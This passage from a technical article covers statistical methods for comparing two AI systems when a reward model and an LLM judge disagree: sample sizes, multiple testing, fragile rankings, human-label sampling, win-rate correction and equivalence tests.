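Coupling leaves the win-loss difference unchanged but removes many wins and losses that would have cancelled out. On tests with known answers, Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that coupling reached the same precision with up to 75% fewer samples. The reduction was largest for very similar models and disappeared for very different ones.

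They also tried coupling with a judge, having GPT-4o compare six versions of Llama on 500 prompts with ten seeds each. Coupling increased the number of ties between the 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed 8-bit version by 24%. These two shared first place when the models generated answers independently, but the original model ranked first alone with coupling.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that coupling can change a ranking of three or more models even with unlimited data. They rank each model by the share of all comparisons it wins, which falls when ties increase. In their worked example, the average win-loss difference would give the same order with or without coupling. A developer who uses coupling should therefore report the win-loss difference and not compare decided win rates with those from independent runs.

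The method suits two variants of one model because both must use the same token vocabulary. It also requires control over how each model samples, which many commercial services don't offer. It doesn't reduce evaluator bias.

### Several tests and repeated checks

A 5% false-positive rate applies to one planned test. If a developer tests 20 independent pairs of equal systems, the chance of at least one false winner is 64%. Trying two evaluators and reporting whichever gives a significant result also raises the chance of a false positive, to almost 10% if their errors are independent.

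The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Kotawala calculates that the correction multiplies the required number of prompts by about 2.1 for 40 comparisons. Holm's version is never stricter and usually gives more power.

The 500-prompt example involved three tests, one for each evaluator and one for the difference between them. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to 1.7%, and the 2.6% p-value for the difference is above that. If the developer had decided in advance to test only whether the evaluators disagreed, no correction would be necessary. Otherwise, the evidence of disagreement is suggestive but not firm.

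Stopping as soon as a result becomes significant also produces false winners. A developer who checks after every 100 prompts, up to 500, has about a 14% chance of declaring a winner between equal systems. Fixing the number of prompts in advance avoids this. Sequential tests let a developer check at any time, but Kotawala found that they roughly doubled the number of questions needed on MMLU-Pro.

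### How large are common benchmarks?

The sample-size formula also gives the smallest difference that a test of a given size can detect with 80% power.

| Test | Prompts | Without ties | With 40% ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-bench | 80 | 30 points | 23 points |
| The 500-prompt example | 500 | 12 points | 10 points |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 2.8 points | 2.2 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 2.6 points | 2.0 points |

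Only very large tests can separate systems a few points apart. A half-credit win rate of 52%, which is a 4-point win-loss difference, takes about 4,900 prompts to detect if there are no ties. For tests with fewer than 100 prompts, the formulas here are only rough guides. Arawjo also warns against using bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, for tests that small.

HellaSwag and MMLU-Pro have answer keys, so they don't need a judge. A question counts as a tie when both systems are right or both are wrong. These ties are common, so the tests can detect smaller gaps than the table shows. Still, Kotawala found that many published gaps were too small for the tests used to detect them.

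He measured this with a resolution ratio, the number of questions in a test divided by the number needed to detect the observed gap with 80% power. A pair is unresolved if the ratio is below 1. Among five open models compared on four tests, 11 of 40 pairs were unresolved. These were all seven pairs with gaps of up to 2 percentage points and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. All pairs with wider gaps were resolved. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, four of the nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved, or six after allowing for the grouping of questions by subject.

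The models in an unresolved pair aren't necessarily equal, and the gap between them may even be statistically significant. A resolution ratio of 1 requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors, while significance requires only 1.96. On HellaSwag, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differed by 0.46 points. Two standard tests gave p-values of 4.9% and 5.4%, but the resolution ratio was only about a half. In the 500-prompt example, the ratio is 0.23 for the reward model and 0.26 for the judge, so each would need about four times as many prompts to reach 1.

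Kotawala also warns that some sample-size calculators can lead users to test too few prompts. These calculators are designed for separate groups, and users may adjust the result incorrectly when both systems answer the same prompts. In his example, the correct number was 1,028 prompts, but three of the five formulas and tools he checked led to 515 after the incorrect adjustment.

#### Rankings that depend on a few votes

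A large vote total doesn't guarantee a clear leader. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the fewest votes whose removal would change first place. Their program estimates each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the ranking.

| Data | Evaluator | Votes removed to change first place | Share of all votes |
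|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-bench | LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4-1106-preview surprisingly lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of the same model. Neither rankings based on human votes nor those based on LLM verdicts were consistently more fragile.

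Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged answers to carefully designed questions. It also includes only six models, and a ranking is harder to reverse when the leaders are further apart. But its thousands of votes cover only 80 questions, so they cannot show how the models would do on a wide range of other prompts.

This check removes the votes whose loss would change the ranking most, so it can't replace a significance test. In a direct comparison of two systems with 57,477 votes and no ties, a lead of about 470 votes is barely significant. Removing 471 of the leader's wins, or 0.8% of the votes, would reverse it, so a significant lead can still be fragile by this measure. But if removing two votes changes first place, the order of the top two models is effectively undecided.

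Arena now shows this uncertainty by publishing a rank spread beside each model's position, from the best to the worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. It treats models with overlapping spreads as tied. This rule is cautious because two confidence intervals can overlap even when a direct test finds a significant difference, as happened with the two evaluators in the 500-prompt example.

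## What should be done when the two disagree?

When a reward model and an LLM judge prefer different systems, neither averaging their results nor trusting the evaluator with the better reputation shows which system is better. The procedure below starts with checks that cost almost nothing and leaves human labels until last because they are expensive.

1. State the decision and the smallest difference that would change it. If switching systems is costly, the developer might require a lead of 5 points on the win-loss scale. Fixing this number before seeing the results prevents anyone from choosing one that suits a favourite.
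2. Tabulate the two evaluators' verdicts jointly, as in the 500-prompt example. The totals cannot show whether the disagreement comes from opposite verdicts or from ties.
3. Check whether either result excludes zero. If only one does, the other evaluator has not settled the question, and the two may not conflict at all. In the example, neither does.
4. Inspect the ties and count the order flips. A flip is a comparison that the judge failed to resolve, and better instructions may resolve it more cheaply than human labels would.
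5. Check whether anyone trained or selected either system using one of the evaluators. If so, a win for that system under that evaluator counts for less, and a loss counts for more.
6. Collect blind human labels, or verified answers where a program or an answer key can check them. Blind means that the labellers know neither which system wrote an answer nor what the evaluators chose.

Only the last step can show which evaluator is wrong. Adding more LLM judges is a poor substitute because judges share many of their mistakes.

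### Which prompts should people label?

Which prompts the developer should label depends on what the labels are for. To learn whether the reward model or the LLM judge makes more mistakes, the developer should label the prompts on which they disagree. When both pick the same winner, they are either both right or both wrong, so a label cannot show which is more accurate. To learn which system is better, the developer needs labels from every kind of prompt.

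Suppose the developer in the example labels all 105 prompts with opposite verdicts, plus a random fifth of the others.

| Evaluators' verdicts | Prompts | Labelled | A better | B better | Equal | Weight of each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite winners | 105 | 105 | 60 | 33 | 12 | 1 |
| Same winner | 200 | 40 | 17 | 21 | 2 | 5 |
| Judge calls a tie | 195 | 39 | 9 | 12 | 18 | 5 |
| **Total** | **500** | **184** | **86** | **66** | **32** | |

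A leads by 86 to 66 in the raw label counts, a win-loss difference of +10.9 points. But prompts with opposite verdicts account for 57% of the labels and only 21% of all prompts. To correct for this, the developer weights each label by the inverse of its prompt's chance of selection, so a label from a group sampled at one in five counts five times. B then leads by 198 to 190, a difference of −1.6 points for A. If the developer had labelled only the 105 disputed prompts, weighting could not have corrected the result, because the other prompts would have had no chance of selection.

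The distortion can be large. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled 168 images, with an equal number for each score the judge gave. Without reweighting, the estimate of the judge's bias in one experimental condition was off by more than 0.38, although the four people's average labels ranged only from 0.82 to 1.26.

The labels also show how accurate each evaluator was on the disputed prompts. Suppose 93 of these prompts had a human winner, and the reward model agreed with people on 63 of them and the judge on 30. The reward model is clearly more accurate on these prompts, yet the weighted result leans towards B, the judge's choice. An evaluator can agree with people on most disputed prompts and still pick the wrong system overall, because its errors on the other prompts also count.

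Concentrating labels on disagreements also reduces precision. The weighted estimate has a margin of error of about 15 points, while 184 labels on randomly chosen prompts would give about 13. Even labelling all 500 prompts would leave a margin of about 8 points. This calculation is worth doing before paying anyone, since the labels may help explain a good deal about the evaluators without settling which system is better.

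Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested ways of choosing which items humans should label to estimate a system's average. They took datasets with human labels for every item, revealed a quarter of the labels and measured how close each method came to the average from all the labels. As a starting point, they recommend grouping the items by automatic score, labeling the same fraction of each group and weighting the groups by size. On their preference datasets, sampling without the score groups raised the squared error by 7% to 62%.

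Collecting more human labels where the automatic scorer seemed uncertain was riskier, because the scorer's confidence poorly predicted where it was wrong. Across 19 question-answering systems, the change in squared error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the scorer was almost certain about its top-scoring group, so the rule cut that group's labels from 25 to five, although people had rejected 23% of the answers in that group.

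### Searching for the sharpest disagreements

If the aim is to expose an evaluator's weaknesses, the developer can search for disagreements instead of waiting for them. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, do this for reward models with a method they call PMDC. They rescale each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For two answers x and y to the same prompt, they then calculate how far two reward models differ about the gap:

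discrepancy = |(s₁(x) − s₁(y)) − (s₂(x) − s₂(y))|

The answer pairs with the largest discrepancy go to an arbiter, which must pick the better answer in each. Comparing ten reward models two at a time gives 45 matchups, so using ten answer pairs per matchup required 450 judgements. Judging every pair among five answers to each of 1,000 prompts would have required 10,000. Using only five answer pairs per matchup gave nearly the same ranking as using 100.

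Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with the arbiter on 91.6% of its cases, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on 24.9%. When two reward models pick opposite answers, exactly one can match the arbiter, so the ten models' rates must average about 50% however good the models are. They average 49.9%. The 24.9% therefore means that the model matched the arbiter in only about a quarter of its sharpest disagreements with the other nine, not that it is wrong three-quarters of the time.

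A similar search works for a reward model and a judge. The developer starts with prompts on which the judge picked one system in both orders and the reward model scored the other much higher. Reading a few dozen of these may reveal a pattern, such as the reward model favoring padding when the judge does not. Luo and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the arbiter, and it matched the majority of three researchers on 94.5% of 200 pairs. But when the disagreement involves an LLM judge, an LLM arbiter may make the same errors as the judge, so people should decide.

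### Collecting the labels

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) offers a workable design for human labelling. The study sampled 120 of 2,160 AI agent episodes according to how the evaluators disagreed, and recorded the sampling weights. Two people labelled each sampled episode separately, without seeing the model's name or any automatic verdict. They still differed on at least one question in 62 episodes, and settled those differences by going through the evidence together. A developer should therefore plan for at least two labellers and decide in advance how to resolve their differences.

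Ties cause much of the disagreement. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared the same 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of the pairs they disagreed on, the split was between a tie and a winner. Instructions that define how small a difference counts as a tie should reduce such disagreements.

The labelled set may also be unusually hard. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) oversampled examples on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the existing labels, and it cautions readers about Claude's own score on the resulting dataset. Similarly, an evaluator's accuracy on disputed prompts does not measure its overall accuracy.

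### Correcting the win rate

With labels, a developer can estimate how often an evaluator errs in each direction and correct its win rate. As before, p is A's true share of wins, and qA and qB are the evaluator's accuracies on prompts where A and B are better. The earlier error formula gives the measured share from these three numbers. Solving it for p gives:

p = (measured share + qB − 1) / (qA + qB − 1)

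In the earlier example, accuracies of 70% and 78% turned a true share of 52% into a measured 47%. The correction recovers the true share: (0.47 + 0.78 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.78 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.48 = 52%.

The correction magnifies uncertainty because it divides by 0.48, which roughly doubles any error in the measured share. The accuracies are estimates too. Lee and colleagues combine both sources. If m is the measured share on N prompts, and people preferred A on nA of the labelled prompts and B on nB, then:

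standard error = √( m(1 − m)/N + p²qA(1 − qA)/nA + (1 − p)²qB(1 − qB)/nB ) / (qA + qB − 1)

The table applies this to 500 prompts, with the labels split evenly between prompts where people preferred A and prompts where they preferred B.

| How the developer knows the accuracies | A's share, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| No correction | 47% ± 4.4 points |
| Known exactly | 52% ± 9.1 points |
| Estimated from 1,000 labels | 52% ± 10.7 points |
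| Estimated from 200 labels | 52% ± 15.6 points |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest, but it is centered on the wrong number. The bottom row is also discouraging because the developer could get a margin of 6.9 points by ignoring the judge and counting 200 human votes on random prompts. Lee and colleagues prove that this correction beats human votes alone only if the judge's accuracy exceeds about 85%, assuming the systems are evenly matched and the judge is equally accurate in both directions.

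In their Chatbot Arena test, they estimated the judge's accuracies from a tenth of the votes. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, and its 95% intervals contained the human win rate at least 95% of the time. But those intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, far too wide to tell which of two closely matched models had the higher win rate.

A different method, prediction-powered inference, handles ties more easily. The developer takes the judge's average over all prompts and adds the average gap between people's scores and the judge's (human minus judge) on a random labelled sample. Suppose the judge's win-loss difference for A is −5 points on all 500 prompts. On 100 labelled prompts, people give A +2 and the judge gives it −6. The gap is 8 points, so the corrected difference is +3. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts track people's poorly,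 which limits the error a bad judge can add. Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using this way if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor to use below 0.2. Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

A third option is to model the reasons for the judge's errors. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* by Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) assumes that people and the judge respond to the same hidden difference in quality, but that features such as length also shift the judge's view. Cut-off points divide the hidden scale into a win for one answer, a tie and a win for the other. Fitting the model to a small set of human labels estimates the shifts and the cut-offs, so the judge's ties remain ties instead of becoming half-wins. The method improved agreement with people for six judges, but it relies on the developer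 to list the features that matter.

### Accuracies must come from the pair in question

Correcting a win rate with a judge accuracy taken from a published test saves money, but it can make the estimate worse. Suppose the developer knows only that the judge is right 74% of the time and uses that figure for both qA and qB. The correction then gives (0.47 + 0.74 − 1) / 0.48 = 44%, which is further from the true share of 52% than the uncorrected 47%.

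Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure with real models. Judges marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as right or wrong. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen according to the answer key, but the marks from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of judge accuracies put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from −49 to −19. Mistral Large could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did much better with Qwen's, so the shared accuracies were badly wrong for at least one model.

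Prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points. The direction was right, but the estimate was three times the true gap, and its interval excluded the true value.

A shared correction can misstate the gap between two close systems even when the judge seems equally accurate on both. In mathematics, the two models were 0.3 points apart and the judge's accuracy did not differ significantly between them, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Labels on outputs from both systems are therefore worth paying for.

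### How many labels can a judge save?

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much any unbiased correction of a judge's verdicts can reduce the need for human labels. They consider evaluations in which each answer passes or fails, and let ρ be the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, n human labels give an estimate no more precise than n / (1 − ρ²) human labels would give alone. They then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the true marks no more often than the system being evaluated passes. In that case, a developer who would have needed 1,000 human labels without the judge still needs at least 500.

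In their tests, the gain was usually less than a factor of two, and often much less. It was larger when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. The gain can also be larger when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised evaluator.

The condition about the judge's agreement rarely holds in a direct comparison of two close systems, because each system "passes" only about half the time and most judges are right more often than that. The limit based on ρ still applies. For the judge with accuracies of 70% and 78%, ρ² is about 0.23, so it could save at most 23% of the labels. To save half, a judge would need to be about 85% accurate in both directions.

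### Sending uncertain cases to a strong judge

A developer could also combine the evaluators, using the reward model for most prompts because it takes less compute, and a strong LLM judge for the rest. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Their reward model reads both answers together and estimates how much the pair differs from its training data. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the system sends the pair to the judge.

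A reward model's uncertainty about unfamiliar answers differs from a small score gap. Two answers may score almost the same because people would split evenly over them, and then a judge has little to add. If the answers are unlike anything in the reward model's training data, a judge that generalises better may help. On two sets of test pairs, sending the unfamiliar pairs to the judge improved accuracy more than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

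The method makes individual verdicts more accurate for a given cost, which is useful in training, but it is less suited to resolving a disagreement between the evaluators. A reward model can be confident but wrong about a familiar kind of answer, such as a long and well-formatted one, and the method never sends those cases to the judge. The threshold can also decide the winner. In the 500-prompt example, A leads by 30 if no prompts go to the judge and B leads by 25 if all of them do, so the leader changes at some threshold in between. A developer who uses routing should fix the threshold in advance and check the combined verdicts against human labels, as with any other evaluator.

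### "No difference found" and "shown equivalent"

If neither evaluator finds a significant winner, that is only weak evidence that the systems are equally good. To show equivalence, the developer needs evidence that the difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. This margin is the smallest difference that matters, as set in the first step of the procedure.

The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests, known as TOST. One checks that A is not behind by as much as the margin, and the other that A is not ahead by as much. Both succeed at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. With a margin of 5 points, different intervals would lead to different conclusions:

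| 90% interval for A's win-loss difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| +6 to +14 points | A is better by enough to matter |
| +1 to +4 points | A is better, but not by enough to matter |
| −3 to +4 points | The systems are equivalent for this purpose |
| −11 to +1 points | The test has not settled the question |

In the example, the 90% interval runs from −1.3 to +13.3 points under the reward model and from −10.7 to +0.7 under the judge. Both intervals include zero and neither fits inside the margin, so the developer has shown neither a difference nor equivalence.

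A difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points to compare models' scores in the two languages. Four of the 12 models showed a significant gap, but none exceeded 4.8 points, and all 12 passed the test.

The margin needs a justification, because any two systems count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough. For scores out of 100, *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points, which is about a fifth of a standard deviation and less than the usual disagreement between human raters, and also reported results for wider margins. Many developers state no margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none was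 based on a numerical margin set in advance.

Equivalence takes a lot of data. If the systems are truly equal, D is the share of comparisons with a winner and the margin is a proportion, an 80% chance of passing requires:

N = 8.56 × D / margin²

For a 5-point margin, this means about 3,400 prompts with the reward model and 2,100 with the judge. Singh uses a constant of 6.18, which gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of success. But both tests must succeed, and the chance of that is only 60%, so Singh's sample sizes are too small for 80% power. They are still larger than many developers use. In one of Singh's comparisons, two compressed versions of a model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics problems, but exactly one of them was right on 17.7% of the problems. Showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems by Singh's formula.

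Passing the test shows only that the evaluator has no strong preference. If the judge's errors halve the true lead, as in an earlier example, a measured difference of up to 5 points could mean a true difference of up to 10. The developer should either tighten the margin to allow for this or run the test on human labels.

### A model report

Suppose the developer finds that 120 of the judge's 195 ties were order flips and that neither evaluator played any part in training or selecting the systems. Without human labels, a report on the example could read:

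> Systems A and B answered the same 500 prompts. The reward model preferred A on 265 and B on 235, a win-loss difference of +6.0 points for A (95% interval −2.7 to +14.7). The LLM judge compared each pair in both orders and preferred A on 140 and B on 165, a difference of −5.0 points (−11.8 to +1.8). The other 195 counted as ties, including 120 on which the judge's pick changed with the order. The two evaluators chose opposite winners on 105 prompts. Neither evaluator was used to train or select the systems. With a margin of 5 points, set in advance, the results do not establish that either system is better or that the two are equivalent. There are no human labels to show which evaluator is more accurate on this pair.
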